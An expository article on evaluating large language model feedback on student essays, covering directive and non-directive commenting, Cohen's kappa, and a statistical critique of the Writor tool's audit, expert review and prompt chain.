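# Evaluating Large Language Model Feedback on Student Essays: Appropriateness, Non-Directiveness and Praise Quality

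## What writing feedback is for and what can be judged about it

Writing feedback is commentary that a reader gives a writer on a draft, usually so that the writer can revise it or do better on the next one. In schools and colleges, teachers supply most of it. Sommers (1982), in *Responding to Student Writing*, reported the usual estimate that teachers spend 20 to 40 minutes commenting on each paper. With her figures of twenty students and eight papers each, one class takes a teacher between 53 and 107 hours a semester. Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, can comment on the same papers in seconds. The quality of their comments is harder to judge, partly because a comment can be good in one respect and bad in another.

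### One paragraph and four comments

Suppose a ninth grader hands in this:

> Our school should start at 9:00 instead of 7:40. My brother fell asleep on the bus three times in October and missed his stop, and he goes to bed at ten. Studies prove teenagers need more sleep. If school started later, everyone would get better grades.

Four readers each leave a comment:

- "Great work! You're a really engaging writer."
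- "Telling us your brother is in bed by ten answers the reader who thinks tired students just stay up too late."
- "Change your last sentence to: 'A later start would let students sleep longer and concentrate in class, which could raise their grades.'"
- "What would someone who doubts that sleep affects grades want to know before reaching your last sentence?"

The compliment and the remark about bedtime are praise, which identifies something the essay does well. The rewritten sentence and the question about the doubter are critiques, which identify something to improve. Both critiques concern the paragraph's unexplained jump from sleep to grades.

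A comment first has to be right about the essay. The Writor audit, a 2026 check of an LLM writing tool's comments, calls this appropriateness. A critique is appropriate if it identifies a real issue and stays focused on it, and praise is appropriate if it identifies a real strength. "Add an example from your own life" would fail because the essay already has one, the brother on the bus. Other rubrics use the same word for different criteria, so appropriateness scores from different studies aren't directly comparable.

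Feedback also differs in how much of the work it leaves to the student. The rewritten sentence is directive feedback because it prescribes a change. The question is non-directive, or facilitative, because it leads the student to reflect and leaves the decision to her. The rewritten sentence also contains copyable text, which is wording the student could paste straight into the essay. Directive comments often contain copyable text, but not always. "Add a sentence explaining how sleep affects grades" is directive but contains nothing to paste.

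Specificity is how much a comment refers to the content of the particular essay. A rough test is whether the comment would make equal sense on another student's essay. The compliment would, and so would "How could you make your argument stronger?", which is non-directive but gives the student almost nothing to work with.

### Where the non-directive ideal comes from

Teachers had these concerns long before LLMs. Sommers and two colleagues studied how thirty-five teachers at New York University and the University of Oklahoma commented on first and second drafts, and interviewed some of the teachers and their students. Sommers found that most of the comments could be "rubber-stamped, from text to text," and that teachers took over the students' texts, so students made whatever changes the teacher wanted instead of asking what they themselves wanted to say. Some followed every comment and produced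 a worse draft. For contrast, the researchers ran one of the essays through Writer's Workbench, a set of programs from Bell Laboratories that flagged errors and wordy phrases within minutes. Sommers thought the software's calm language compared well with the hostility of most of the teachers.

Two years later, *The Idea of a Writing Center* (North, 1984) supplied the slogan: "Our job is to produce better writers, not better writing." Stephen North directed the writing center at the State University of New York at Albany, where students brought drafts to a tutor. He was tired of colleagues who treated the center as a repair service. One told him he wouldn't send a student there unless the student made something like twenty-five errors per page. On North's view, the tutor uses the draft to work on how the student writes, and succeeds if the student changes, even when the text doesn't improve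 right away.

North called his approach a "pedagogy of direct intervention." His tutors questioned, praised, criticized and badgered students, and might even compose aloud while the student watched. The hands-off approach came later, with Jeff Brooks's 1991 essay on minimalist tutoring, which EBSCO's *Writing Centers* credits with introducing and popularizing the philosophy. According to Sexton's *Minimalist Tutoring…Online?* (2015), Brooks started from North's premise that tutoring exists to make better writers and concluded that tutors should do as little as possible to the paper. On this view, a tutor who fixes a student's work has become an editor. Critics have since objected that some students need plainer direction.

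Liu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) apply this argument to software in *From Crafting Text to Crafting Thought*. They argue that AI writing assistants produce finished edits so easily that they risk becoming the "fix-it shops" that writing centers once were. Their tool, Writor, comments on drafts and avoids giving the student text to copy.

The analogy is reasonable, but there is less evidence for it than its long history might suggest. North conceded that nobody knew much about what happens in a tutorial "in other than a practitioner's anecdotal way." He was also describing fifty-minute conversations, three or four per writer, in which a tutor could see that a question had failed and ask another. Someone who writes comments in a margin can do this only if the student writes back.

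The terms "directive" and "facilitative" come from research on teachers' written comments. Richard Straub, who is often credited with the distinction, called it a simplistic dualism in *The Concept of Control in Teacher Response* (1996), where he examined what four well-known composition teachers had written on one student's paper. He and Ronald Lunsford had already described a finer scale in *Twelve Readers Reading* (1995), with six styles of response ordered from most to least teacher control. The comments in the right-hand column are invented, and all of them address the jump from sleep to grades.

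| Style | What the teacher mainly does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Authoritarian | Corrects | "Unsupported claim. Fix." |
| Directive | Directs | "You need to explain how sleep affects grades." |
| Advisory | Guides | "You might add a sentence about what tired students are like in class." |
| Socratic | Prompts | "Isn't it harder to concentrate when you're tired?" |
| Dialectic | Questions | "How does more sleep turn into better grades?" |
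| Analytical | Reflects | "I follow you as far as teenagers needing sleep. Then I'm at grades and I don't know how I got there." |

The example in the Socratic row is phrased as a question but gives the student the answer. Straub and Lunsford distinguish closed questions, which imply what the teacher wants, from open questions, which leave the student to consider possibilities on her own. Counting question marks to measure non-directiveness would therefore include both kinds.

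The table also shows that a comment's directiveness is separate from the point it makes. *Types of response*, a University of Waterloo teaching guide based on Straub's work, observes that an instructor can often put the same information in several different modes. A finding that a model's comments are too directive therefore does not show that the model picked the wrong issues, and rewording the comments may be enough to fix them.

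The boundaries between these categories are not sharp, however. A reader, Jean Chandler, wrote to the journal that she saw little difference between "Can you elaborate on this point?" and "I suggest you elaborate on this point." Straub largely agreed, replying that "can you" questions often work like suggestions and that his categories showed typical degrees of control, "not a firm hierarchy." Researchers on LLM feedback have mostly kept the simple split between facilitative and directive comments anyway. *SEFORA* (Peyghambari Oskoui, Almousa and colleagues, 2026) defines facilitative comments as inviting the writer's own reflection and directive ones as prescribing changes, citing Straub's article. Two categories are much easier to code than six, but a coder with only two must classify "You might add a sentence about…" as one or the other.

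### Feedback can lower performance

Feedback often helps, but it can also make performance worse. *The effects of feedback interventions on performance* (Kluger and DeNisi, 1996) pooled decades of experiments in which people received information about how they had performed, with 607 effect sizes from 23,663 observations. On average, feedback improved performance by *d* = 0.41, where *d* is the difference between the group with feedback and the group without it, divided by the standard deviation of the scores. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person who got feedback did better than about 66% of those who didn't. But more than a third of the interventions made performance worse, and neither sampling error nor whether the feedback was positive or negative could explain this.

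John Hattie and Helen Timperley found a larger average in a broader pool. Hattie and Timperley (2007), in *The Power of Feedback*, combined twelve earlier meta-analyses and got 0.79, about twice the typical effect of the school influences Hattie had catalogued. The separate meta-analyses ranged from 0.12 to 1.24, so the average hides a lot. The strongest results came where students received information about a task and how to do it better, and praise did much less. (They also summarize Kluger and DeNisi with slightly different figures: 470 effects, an average of 0.38 and 32% negative.)

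In their summary, feedback had an average effect of 0.55 on simple tasks and 0.03, close to zero, on very complex ones. Writing an argument is a complex task by most standards. Many of these experiments took place outside classrooms, and none involved comments from a modern LLM, so 0.03 is not an estimate of how much essay comments help, but it is a good reason not to assume that they do.

Hattie and Timperley attribute the variation to what the feedback is about. In their model, useful feedback answers three questions for the student: where am I going, how am I going, and where to next? It can address the task, the process behind the task, the student's monitoring of her own work, or the student as a person. "You're a really engaging writer" is about the person and answers none of the three questions. The rewritten sentence answers "where to next?" for this task only. The question about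 a doubting reader gives the student a way to check her reasoning that she could also use on her next essay, which is roughly what North wanted. Whether she uses it is an empirical question that can't be settled by the comment's wording.

### Four ways to evaluate feedback

Researchers have four main ways of finding out whether feedback is good, and each of them answers a different question.

In a rubric audit, people code every comment against written criteria, such as whether it contains copyable text, whether the issue it raises is real, and whether it refers to this essay. An audit can cover hundreds of comments and show exactly which property a model gets wrong, and another team can repeat it. But it depends on the right criteria having been chosen, and coders who see only the comments miss the context in which they were written. Fife and O'Neill (1997), in *Re-seeing Research on Response*,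 criticized Straub's own method for ignoring this context. They argued that if students begin by writing their own assessment of a draft, the teacher's comment continues a conversation that the student started, which changes the balance of control however the comment is worded.

Researchers can also ask experts to judge a feedback tool. Liu and colleagues had 30 writing instructors, tutors and AI researchers review Writor through a survey and follow-up interviews. The experts judged its non-directive approach equal or superior to that of commercial chatbots, and the strongest support came from educators skeptical of AI in writing. Experts notice problems that no rubric lists, and their opinion affects whether a school will adopt a tool. But they weigh the qualities of feedback differently from one another, so an average rating can combine different ideas of good feedback. Their approval can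 also be circular, because tutors trained to avoid giving answers will probably like a tool that does the same, whether or not students learn more from it.

Reference-based evaluation avoids having to define good feedback by comparing a model's comments with what an instructor wrote on the same text. Peyghambari Oskoui and colleagues, who built their SEFORA collection of student essays for this purpose, argue that an instructor's judgment, though not the only valid target, is the most defensible one available because the instructor knows the assignment and the goals of the course. The method shows whether a model's comments raise the same issues as a particular teacher's, but it can't show that an unmatched comment is wrong. If the teacher wrote about the jump from sleep to grades and the model's comment was about which studies the student had in mind, that comment would count as a miss even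 though it was fair. The method also can't detect weaknesses in the teacher's own feedback, so a model that perfectly imitated the teachers in Sommers's study would get full marks for generic comments that could go on any essay.

The most direct way to judge feedback is to observe what students do with it. Virostek's *A transactional view of composition instruction* followed a teacher's written comments to eight tenth graders through to their revisions. Over 70% of the comments prompted a revision, and 56% had the effect the teacher intended. Questions had the highest rates, at 76% and 62%. These percentages may not generalize, because the group was very small and the teacher had developed a commenting strategy for each student. Patton and Taylor's *Re-evaluating Directive Commentary in an Engineering Activity System* (2013) covered more steps, tracing how 30 engineering students read the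 comments, what they revised and how faculty judged the result.

Only this kind of study can show that feedback changed anything, but a change in the draft is still ambiguous. A student who pastes in the rewritten sentence about sleep has followed the comment completely and improved the paragraph, but she may have learned nothing. To find out whether she is a better writer, in North's sense, a researcher would need to see something she wrote later without help, and ideally compare it with the work of similar students who got different comments or none.

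### Cohen's kappa

Rubric audits need some assurance that the codes reflect the comments and not the mood of one coder. The usual check is to have two people code the same items separately and see how often they agree. Raw agreement flatters them, because two people who answered at random would agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa, named after the psychologist Jacob Cohen, corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

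A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is what chance alone would give.

Suppose two coders, Ana and Ben, read 100 comments and mark whether each contains copyable text. They both say yes to 45, both say no to another 45, and disagree on the remaining 10, so observed agreement is 0.90. Each coder says yes half the time, so by chance they would both say yes to 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 of the comments and both say no to another 0.25, which makes chance agreement 0.50. Kappa is (0.90 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.80, a good result.

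Next they mark whether each comment is appropriate, and nearly all of them are. They agree on 90 and split on 10 again.

| | Copyable text? | Appropriate? |
|---|---|---|
| Both say yes | 45 | 90 |
| Both say no | 45 | 0 |
| Only Ana says yes | 5 | 5 |
| Only Ben says yes | 5 | 5 |
| Observed agreement | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Chance agreement | 0.50 | 0.905 |
| Kappa | 0.80 | −0.05 |

Observed agreement hasn't changed, but kappa has fallen below zero. Each coder now says yes 95% of the time, so chance agreement is 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.905, slightly higher than the observed agreement. The result is harsh but meaningful. Ana and Ben each found five inappropriate comments but none in common, so there is no sign that they agree on what an inappropriate comment looks like.

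That verdict rests on little evidence. If both coders had marked two of the ten disputed comments inappropriate, one flagged by each coder, kappa for appropriateness would rise from −0.05 to 0.29. The same change to the copyable-text codes, with two disputed comments becoming a shared no, would raise kappa only from 0.80 to 0.84. When nearly every item gets the same code, kappa depends heavily on a few rare cases. In an extreme case, if Ana says yes to all 100 comments and Ben to 99, they agree 99% of the time but kappa is exactly zero. If both say yes to everything, kappa is undefined because the formula divides zero by zero.

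Low kappa alongside high raw agreement is very common with LLM feedback, because models are often so consistent that nearly all their comments pass a given criterion or nearly all fail it. The criterion may be vague, or the sample may just have too few comments in the rarer category to tell. Researchers can check by counting how many comments each coder put in that category and, if there are only a few, coding more comments of that kind. A high kappa doesn't show that the coders are right, because two coders who misread the essay in the same way will still agree.

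## The Writor audit: a yes-or-no rubric for critiques and praise

Liu and colleagues at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign built Writor, a prototype that comments on drafts without rewriting them, and presented it in April 2026 at CHI, a large conference on human-computer interaction. It runs on GPT-4.1-mini, a small model that OpenAI has since superseded, so its scores don't show how a current model would score. The rubric is more lastingly useful because it breaks the question of whether feedback is good into twelve yes-or-no questions for a coder to answer.

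### From ten tutors to one line in a prompt

The design started with hour-long interviews with ten writing center tutors from three US universities. Six were graduate students and four were undergraduates, and they averaged about two years of experience. Eight told students how a passage came across to a reader instead of correcting it, and eight used examples and analogies. One tutor who used analogies explained introductions through an imaginary paper about apples, which opens with their history and works its way to a thesis. The same tutor had a rule of never giving a student more than four words in a row, because students who heard a whole sentence sometimes answered, "Oh, that's what I like."

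Half of the tutors doubted that AI could understand student writing. One said that ChatGPT "sounds like the classmate who didn't do the reading."

Liu and colleagues turned the interviews and the writing center literature into seven guidelines for software. Feedback should build the writer's confidence, use examples and analogies, convey a reader's reactions, fit the assignment, invite conversation and respond to what the writer wants to work on. The remaining guideline is called "Preserve the writer's voice" in Language Interaction Lab's *How do you have an AI help you write* (2026), a blog post from the same group, and "non-directive feedback" in the paper's list of features. These are different aims, since a comment like "Cut your third sentence" is very directive but leaves the writer's voice alone.

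A student using Writor first describes the assignment, the likely reader and any areas of concern. Writor proposes five goals. The student picks some or adds others, then pastes in the draft. Writor highlights sentences and attaches a card to each, for a total of up to five critiques and three items of praise. Each critique card has a chat box and a "Find Example" button, which searches the draft for a sentence that already follows the critique. If there isn't one, Writor makes up an example on a different topic.

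Writor produces its critiques in four stages, and its rule against copyable text is one line in the last stage's prompt: "never give users anything to copy and paste directly into their essay." The same prompt specifies an empathetic tone, fewer than 700 characters and an open-ended question at the end. None of the four prompts contains the word "non-directive." Liu and colleagues describe no filter that checks the comments afterwards, so the rule depends on the model following it.

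### The twelve questions

Two of the authors evaluated Writor by separately coding its output for four texts: 24 goals, 24 topics (the broad concerns, such as organization, that Writor selects before it comments), 60 critiques and 36 items of praise. They then resolved their disagreements through discussion. The table converts the published percentages to counts.

| Output | Question | What earns a pass | Passed |
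|---|---|---|---|
| Goals | Relevant? | Clearly fits the assignment or the help the student asked for | 24 of 24 |
| | Specific? | Names concepts or strategies traceable to either of those | 24 of 24 |
| | Fifth goal tailored? | Reflects what the instructor, grader or employer is likely to care about | 4 of 4 |
| Topics | Fits a category? | Is about thesis, organization, development, or audience and purpose | 24 of 24 |
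| | Matches a goal? | Addresses a problem the goals aim at, without adding a new one | 96.00% |
| Critiques | Appropriate? | Identifies the issue correctly and stays on it | 60 of 60 |
| | Any inaccurate information? | No definition given | 59 of 60 had none |
| | Any usable text? | No definition given | 58 of 60 had none |
| | Non-directive? | Encourages reflection and doesn't prescribe an exact fix | 60 of 60 |
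| | Matches the intended type? | Gives a reader's reaction, or an example or analogy, whichever Writor had planned | 53 of 60 |
| Praise | Appropriate? | Is about a real strength | 36 of 36 |
| | Specific? | Refers to detailed content | 33 of 36 |

The reported 96.00% is inconsistent with the number of topics. If 23 of 24 topics matched a goal, the rate would be 95.83%, and 96.00% would need 24 of 25. The number of goals also seems wrong, since five goals for each of four texts makes 20. These small errors change nothing important, but the published examples contain a larger one.

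The rubric has some gaps that aren't visible in the high scores. A critique counts as "appropriate" if it fits the sentence beside it, even if the issue wasn't worth raising or Writor overlooked a worse one. A tool could therefore get full marks for identifying five small, genuine problems in an essay that answers the wrong question. The coders also checked whether praise was specific, but not whether critiques were. Even "How could you make your argument stronger?" would pass the first four critique questions if it sat next to a weak argument.

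The lowest score, 53 of 60, is for whether the critique matched the type Writor had planned. This failure probably matters least, because a student who gets a reader's reaction instead of the planned analogy may be no worse off.

### One kappa for the whole audit

Liu and colleagues report a kappa of 0.79 for the two coders' initial agreement, which they call substantial. This is hard to interpret because it is a single figure for the whole audit. Nearly every output should get a yes on ten of the questions, while nearly every critique should get a no on the questions about inaccurate information and usable text.

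Ana and Ben, the two imaginary coders from the explanation of kappa, judged whether 100 comments were appropriate. Each found five failures, none in common, and their kappa was −0.05. Suppose they do just as badly on all five critique questions, and someone pools the 500 pairs of answers. They agree on 450 of them. Three of the questions normally get a yes and two normally get a no, so each coder has said yes 295 times, or 59% of the time. Chance agreement is therefore 0.59² + 0.41² = 0.516, and kappa is (0.90 − 0.516) / (1 − 0.516) = 0.79.

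So two coders who never agreed on a single failure can reach exactly the kappa that the Writor audit reports. The match is a coincidence and isn't evidence that Writor's coders did the same. They may have agreed well on every question. But coders can raise a pooled kappa just by knowing which answer each question usually gets. Reporting how many comments each coder flagged on each question before they talked, and how many both flagged, would have been more informative.

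Both coders were also creators of Writor and knew what each comment was supposed to do. The sample included no comments from teachers or other tools that might have hidden which ones were Writor's. Liu and colleagues call the coding an internal audit, meant to confirm that the tool worked as designed. It is reasonable for that purpose but much weaker as a measure of feedback quality.

### How much four texts can show

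The true rate may be below 100% even when the score is 60 out of 60. The usual formula for the standard error of a proportion, √(p(1 − p)/n), gives zero when p is 1, which would mean there was no uncertainty. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, use this case to show why the formula is a poor choice for small evaluations. It also does badly in less extreme cases. In their simulations with 100 questions, the formula's 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. They recommend either a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, an older formula that works sensibly near 0% and 100%.

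The lower end of the 95% Wilson interval for a perfect score is n / (n + 1.96²), where n is the number of items scored. For 60 critiques, that is 60 / 63.84, or 94%, so the result is compatible with a model that writes a directive critique about one time in seventeen. The coders found 33 of 36 items of praise specific, which gives an interval of 78% to 97%.

Both intervals are calculated as if the comments were independent, which they aren't. The 60 critiques come from four texts, 15 per text. Writor gives at most five critiques and three items of praise per draft, so the totals of 60 and 36 both fit twelve full runs, presumably three on each text. If an essay has a vague thesis sentence, all three runs are likely to criticize it in much the same way. Another hundred runs on that essay would reveal little about how Writor handles a lab report or a ninth grader's paragraph about school start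 times.

Survey statisticians correct for this with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of comments per text, and ρ measures how similar the scores of comments on the same text are, from 0 (no more similar than scores on different texts) to 1 (identical). Dividing the total number of comments by the design effect gives the number of independent comments that would provide the same amount of information.

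Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested the correction on LLM benchmarks and found a ρ of 0.74 for math problems made from the same template but only 0.037 for programming tasks from the same software project. For the math problems, scores on a test of 100 questions from ten templates varied over three times as much from one draw to the next as scores on a test with 100 templates. Nobody has measured ρ for comments on essays, so the table uses both of Qiu's values.

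| Assumed ρ | 60 critiques are worth | Interval for "non-directive" | 36 items of praise are worth | Interval for "specific" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 60 | 94–100% | 36 | 78–97% |
| 0.037 | 40 | 91–100% | 28 | 76–97% |
| 0.74 | 5 | 58–100% | 5 | 49–99% |

These figures are rough, and the bottom row may be too pessimistic. It is still possible, though, because three runs of one model on the same essay may be about as similar to each other as math problems built from one template.

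The audit's own data can't settle the matter. Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends clustered standard errors, which widen the interval when scores within a group are correlated. But if all 60 critiques pass, no score differs from the average, so the clustered formula also gives a standard error of zero. Even when some critiques fail, Bowyer and colleagues found that clustered standard errors don't produce reliable intervals in small samples. Taking one critique from each of 60 essays would provide 60 independent observations, but coders would have to read 60 essays instead of the four that the Writor coders read.

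### Re-coding the published examples

Liu and colleagues publish one coded example of each kind of output, all from an essay about Edith Wharton's novel *The Age of Innocence*. Most of the codes are convincing on a second reading, but five aren't.

| Example | Question | Published code | Re-coded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Relevant? | No | Yes |
| | Specific? | No | Yes |
| Topic | Fits a category? | Yes | Yes |
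| | Matches a goal? | Yes | Yes |
| Critique | Appropriate? | Yes | Yes |
| | Any inaccurate information? | No | No |
| | Any usable text? | Yes | Yes |
| | Non-directive? | Yes | No |
| | Matches the intended type? | Yes | Only its first few words |
| Praise | Appropriate? | Yes | Yes |
| | Specific? | Yes | No |

The goal is the strangest case. The assignment question is how the novel contrasts "spaces of dreams" with the norms of society, and the goal is to write an arguable thesis about that contrast and about what the Parisian setting reveals. The goal is plainly relevant and includes details taken directly from the assignment. But its published codes are "no" and "no," while according to the summary every goal passed both questions, so the example and the summary can't both describe the same final codes. The most likely explanation is a clerical error in the example, though it could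 also be a goal from outside the 24 or show one coder's answers from before the discussion.

The more important comment is the critique of a sentence in which the student says that the characters' dreams of self-fulfillment contrast with their time, place and society. Writor calls the sentence "somewhat vague" from a reader's perspective and suggests, "Consider refining it to clearly state your main thesis." According to Writor, the thesis should cover how the dream spaces differ from the New York high society around them and "how Paris symbolizes the hope or impossibility in Newland and Ellen's romance." Writor adds that readers will then grasp the essay's focus.

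The coders marked this critique as non-directive. Their definition contrasts encouraging reflection with prescribing an exact fix, but the critique does neither. It tells the student which sentence to change and what the new one must contain, without dictating the wording. The definition doesn't cover fixes that are prescribed but inexact, and the coders decided this case in Writor's favor.

The critique also ends without a question, although Writor's prompt requires one and Liu and colleagues list the closing question among the tool's features. None of the twelve rubric items covers this, so the audit doesn't measure how often the model left the question out.

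The coders correctly found usable text in this critique. The twelve-word phrase about Paris could go into a thesis statement unchanged. If this critique was in the sample of 60, it is one of the two that failed on copyable text, so the coders thought a comment could supply part of a thesis and still be non-directive.

Definitions from two other papers would settle this case. *AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions* (2026), a randomized trial in a large undergraduate course, separates comments that describe a problem from those that describe an action to fix it, which it calls solutions. By that definition, the sentence beginning "Consider refining it" is a solution, however politely it is phrased. The codebook in *LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching* (2026) defines a reader response as a comment that shares the reader's experience "without directly judging the writing or directing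 a change," and it counts a negative judgment as criticism even when it is hedged. Writor's critique opens with "From a reader's perspective," but then judges the sentence and directs a change, so very little of it would count as a reader response.

Two rubrics for AI tutors are also useful here, although they were made mainly for subjects with right answers. *EduFair-Bench* (2026) counts it as an answer leak if the tutor gives away any part of what the student was supposed to work out, even in an equivalent form. For the problem 2 × 12, "20 + 4" is a leak, but repeating what the student has already produced is not. Essays don't have answer keys, so a coder would have to decide what this student was supposed to work out. The contrast between dreams and society was in the assignment and in the student's own sentence. The claim about what Paris symbolizes is closer to the interpretation the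 student should be supplying, so it looks like a leak.

*Rethinking Scaffolding in LLM Tutors* (2026) replaces yes and no with a scale from 1, where the tutor tells the student what to do, to 5, where the tutor leaves the whole step to the student. Level 2 is for replies that mostly tell, with a "token question tacked on." The Wharton critique belongs at about level 2. Adding "How might you revise it?" would satisfy Writor's prompt but would not raise the critique's level, so a closing question isn't enough to show that a comment is non-directive. A drawback of the five-point scale is that coders who agree that a comment is partly directive may still disagree about whether it is a 2 or a 3.

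The praise example has a similar problem. The student wrote that one character wants a space not only without conventions to follow "but entirely without categories to qualify love." Writor called this an excellent sentence that unpacks complex ideas about "societal constraints and personal desire with clarity and depth." Those ideas are the subject of the whole novel, so the compliment would suit nearly any good sentence in nearly any essay about it. The coders marked the compliment specific because it refers to content. A comment on what the sentence does might be, "You go from rules he could break to categories he can't think without, and that makes his wish sound hopeless."

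Some rubrics instead define specificity by location. *FeedEval* (2026), for example, treats feedback as specific if it refers explicitly to relevant parts of the essay. Writor attaches every comment to a highlighted sentence, so if highlighting counts as a reference, even "Great job!" would meet this definition.

A stricter version of the Writor rubric might fail a critique as directive if it names any change the student should make. It might also treat any string of more than four words as copyable if the string would fit into the essay and isn't already in the draft or the assignment. The limit comes from the tutor with the four-word rule, and the exception lets comments quote the student. Praise would have to identify what a sentence accomplishes as well as its topic.

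No one can recalculate the audit with these definitions, because the other 59 critiques aren't published. But Writor's prompts never forbid the model to tell students what to add, so critiques like this one are probably common, and the 100% for non-directiveness could fall substantially. The appropriateness score wouldn't change. A lower score for non-directiveness wouldn't necessarily make Writor a worse tool, since a student who doesn't know what a thesis is may need to hear what one should contain.

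### The review by thirty experts

In June and July 2025, Liu and colleagues also asked people outside the team to try Writor and complete a survey. Forty-four did, and the researchers excluded 14 whose answers looked fake or careless, including some with joke email domains. Of the remaining 30, 23 had taught writing, 11 had tutored in a writing center and 6 had done research on AI writing tools, with some overlap. Eleven also gave interviews. Only 8 of the 30 looked at feedback on a sample student essay. Fourteen chose a sample cover letter and 8 uploaded their own writing, so much of the review isn't about student essays.

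On a five-point scale, the experts rated Writor's overall helpfulness 3.00 on average, which the survey labeled "somewhat helpful." Of the six qualities they scored, the mix of praise and criticism rated highest, at 3.84, and specificity lowest, at 2.77. Accuracy averaged 3.42, although the audit found inaccurate information in only one of 60 critiques. These results are compatible because a critique can misjudge what the essay needs without containing a false statement, and only the experts' ratings could reflect such misjudgments.

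The interviews suggest that specificity did badly because two people found some comments too general and three found some too specific. One tutor complained of both, calling the feedback "a little, general" but also saying that such specific feedback on a highlighted sentence would make them "feel pressured" to change it. Liu and colleagues suggest a slider that lets writers choose how much detail they get. But the complaint about too much specificity is really about directiveness. A precise comment can feel like an order even when it is phrased as an observation, and a coder who sees only the wording will miss this.

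The experts generally rated Writor above other AI tools and below writing instructors and writing center tutors. The study had no control group, and nobody compared Writor's comments with ChatGPT's or a tutor's on the same draft. The survey only named ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek as examples of other tools. The experts were therefore comparing their experience of using Writor for an hour or less with what they remembered or assumed about the alternatives. Liu and colleagues didn't run significance tests, which was sensible with groups as small as six.

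In the paper, educators skeptical of AI had mixed views of Writor, although Language Interaction Lab's summary says that the most skeptical people "liked Writor the most." Seven people with negative attitudes toward AI compared Writor with other AI tools and consistently preferred Writor. But people with negative attitudes often rated the quality of its feedback and its fit with writing center principles lower than the other experts did. Someone who dislikes ChatGPT can strongly prefer Writor to it and still have a low opinion of Writor.

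Familiarity may have helped too. Five of the eleven interviewees had been among the tutors whose interviews shaped the guidelines, and some participants who opposed AI said they took part because they trusted the team's background in writing studies. The interviewees' view that Writor sounds like a writing center, or "like a writing center at 3 AM" as one put it, is good evidence that the tool follows the guidelines. It doesn't show that students would write better, and no students took part.

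### Copyable text in the follow-up chat

The audit covered only the comments Writor makes before the student replies. The expert review gives early evidence about what happens afterwards. Of the 25 experts who answered the question, 21 said Writor never gave them text they could copy and paste. Liu and colleagues checked the other four experts' chat logs and found copyable text in five of 94 turns, each consisting of one user message and one reply from Writor. Some of this text was a full sentence, and some was only part of one, such as an opening phrase.

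Five in 94 is 5.3%, not much above the 3.3% of first critiques that contained copyable text. But the risk grows over a conversation. If every reply had a 5.3% chance of containing copyable text, a chat of eleven turns, the average among the 22 experts who used the feature, would have a 45% chance of producing at least one such reply.

That estimate is too high for a typical user, because the 5.3% comes from four people selected because they had received copyable text. The 22 experts had about 240 turns in total. If the five replies were the only copyable ones in all 240, the rate per turn would be 2.1% and the chance over eleven turns about 21%. This second estimate may well be too low, because Liu and colleagues checked only the four logs and it assumes the other experts noticed and remembered any copyable text they got.

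Longer conversations seem more likely to produce copyable text. The four people who got it averaged more than 23 turns each, while the other 18 averaged about eight. The four may have had more chances to get it, or they may have kept asking until the model supplied it. The published figures don't show which, but Liu and colleagues note that Writor eventually supplied text in some of the longer conversations.

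Writor will probably do worse in chat than in its first comments. When it writes a first critique, only its designers have told it how to word its feedback. In the chat, a student can ask for a sentence, say that the hint didn't help, and ask again. A student facing a deadline will probably push harder than the experts did, since they were mostly writing teachers trying out a tool with no grade at stake.

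Research on AI programming tutors supports the same conclusion. *Adaptive Scaffolding Needs Contingency* (2026) compared how often three tutors had given the learner the entire answer by the end of a session. Tutor A did in three sessions out of five, Tutor B in one out of six, and Tutor C, which adjusted its help to what the learner had just done, in one out of sixteen. Learners asked Tutor C to build the program for them as often as they asked Tutor A, so the difference between those two came from how they responded.

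An audit of Writor's chat could use the same unit. Researchers could script a student who asks more and more bluntly for wording, run the script on several dozen essays, and report the share of conversations in which copyable text appears and how many turns it takes to appear. They would also need to record what happens to students who don't get what they ask for. In the programming study, students showed almost no signs of distress with Tutor A, which gave the most away, and showed them twice as often with Tutor B as with Tutor C.

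## One prompt or four stages: what the Writor comparison measured

Writor produces its critiques by multi-stage generation, in which the model answers a chain of requests and each answer becomes part of the next request. In single-prompt generation, one request returns all the feedback. Liu and colleagues compared the two and found that the chain produced longer critiques with many more nouns. They call this greater specificity, but a noun count is weak evidence that a comment refers to the student's essay. They also didn't report audit rubric results for the single prompt's comments, so the comparison can't show which version gives better feedback.

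### One sentence through four stages

In the audit's Edith Wharton critique, for example, the chain started from the goal of an arguable thesis about the novel's contrast between dreams and society and about what the Parisian setting reveals.

| Stage | What the model has to do | Result for this sentence |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Choose topics | Name up to four urgent problems with thesis, organization, development, or audience and purpose, all relevant to the goals | The essay lacks a concise thesis covering both dreams and the symbolism of Paris |
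| 2. Locate sentences | Match the topics to sentences, keeping the five most significant issues | The sentence about dreams and society |
| 3. Select a feedback type | Choose either a reader's reaction or an example or analogy | A reader's reaction |
| 4. Write the comment | Write an encouraging comment of that type, under 700 characters, with no copyable text and with a question at the end | The sentence is vague, and the thesis should cover the dream spaces and what Paris symbolizes |

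The feedback about Paris becomes more directive at each step. In the goal, the student is meant to work out what Paris means. In stage 1, that meaning is described as missing from the essay, and by stage 4 the comment supplies wording that the student could copy into a thesis: "how Paris symbolizes the hope or impossibility" of the central romance. The rule against copyable text doesn't appear until stage 4, after the earlier stages have determined most of what the comment will be about.

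The Stage 1 prompt that Liu and colleagues print has a slot for the assignment details and goals but none for the essay. The software may have supplied the essay another way, such as in a separate message. If it didn't, the model decided that the essay lacked a concise thesis without having seen it, and was guessing what students usually get wrong on this kind of assignment.

Suppose a student puts a good thesis at the end of her introduction, and stage 1 reports that there isn't one. Stage 2 then has to attach the complaint to a sentence, and the essay's opening line is a likely choice. Stage 3 receives that line in a list of "problematic sentences that need feedback," and stage 4 has to write a comment on it. The stage 3 and stage 4 prompts both include the full essay, so the model could notice the thesis, but neither prompt tells it to check, and neither output format lets it drop a sentence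 from the list.

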